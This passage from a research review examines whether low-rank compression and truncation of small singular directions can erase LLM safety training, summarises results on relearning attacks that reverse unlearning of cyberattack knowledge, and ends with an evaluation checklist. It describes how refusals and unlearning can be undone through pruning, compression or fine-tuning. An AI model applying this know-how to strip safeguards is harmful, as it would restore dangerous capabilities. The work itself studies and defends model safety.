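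The conjecture of Staats and colleagues, that truncating the small singular directions could erase safety training, still needs a test. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, show that small low-rank changes can weaken refusals in Llama 2 chat models while leaving general ability largely intact. They used the layers' outputs on safety-related and ordinary text to look for directions that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that safety training can depend on a few directions, but it doesn't show that those directions have the smallest singular values in the weights.

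Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model, seems to last longer when it changes low-variance directions of the activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, computed the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward activations on the text the model was meant to forget. Standard unlearning mostly changed the components with the largest variance. Attacks that fine-tuned the model on some of the forgotten material often reversed those changes by more than 90 per cent, while changes along low-variance components lasted much better.

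Their simplified theory says that after T steps of relearning, the reversed fraction along a component with variance σₖ² is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c is a constant. If 95 per cent of the change has reversed along one component, only about 3 per cent has reversed along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues used this to design a method, MCU, that removes the mean and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss. They made a model unlearn a set of multiple-choice questions on cyberattacks, let the attacker train it on 80 per cent of the questions, and tested it on the rest. The original uncompressed model had scored 57.6 per cent.

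| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU and MLP Breaking both disrupt the model's internal representations, and CIR removes the leading components from the gradients. MCU by itself barely helped RMU but made a clear difference when combined with CIR. In the CIR pair, accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed within half a point.

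These minor components have low data variance, but they aren't necessarily small singular directions of any weight matrix. Compression may still put them at risk. If the calibration text contains nothing like the forgotten material, whitened truncation could delete the changes that made unlearning durable, and the knowledge might return without any fine-tuning. More generally, storing a safety edit along minor components could protect it from attackers but make compression more likely to remove it by accident. Xiao and colleagues didn't compress their models, so the predicted effect of compression still needs to be tested.

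Evans and Tanner also found that low-rank compression can activate behaviour absent from the full model, so safety tests have to be run on the compressed model.

One could test the conjecture about safety training directly by removing the smallest singular directions from one copy of a chat model and an equal number of randomly chosen directions from another, then comparing how often each copy refuses harmful requests. The test should also include harmless requests, because a badly damaged model may give no harmful answers only because its output is incoherent. If the truncated copy refuses harmful requests less often than the other copy at the same level of general ability, the small directions carry a disproportionate part of the safety training.

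### What to report before and after truncation

An evaluation should give the following for both the original model and the truncated one:

- The rank kept in each matrix, the share of parameters kept, the calibration text, and any training after the cut. If the compressed model had further training, include a copy of the original with the same training.
- Clean accuracy and attacked accuracy as separate figures, with the number of test inputs and the share of unusable replies. With 1000 inputs and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 1.6 points.
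- Attacked accuracy on the inputs that both models get right without an attack.
- Results at several budgets, under attacks run directly on each model with enough steps and restarts to converge.
- Results for perturbations computed on one model and applied to the other, in case small gains have weakened the direct attack's gradients. An input counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.
- The same measurements after deleting an equal number of random directions, which shows whether the choice of directions mattered.
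- The largest singular value of every matrix, if the model had further training after the cut.
- Refusals of harmful requests, with and without jailbreak prompts, and answers to harmless ones.
- Disclosure of personal data from the conversation, and differences in error rates between groups of people.
- If the model has been through unlearning, its accuracy on the forgotten material, both immediately after compression and after a short relearning attack.
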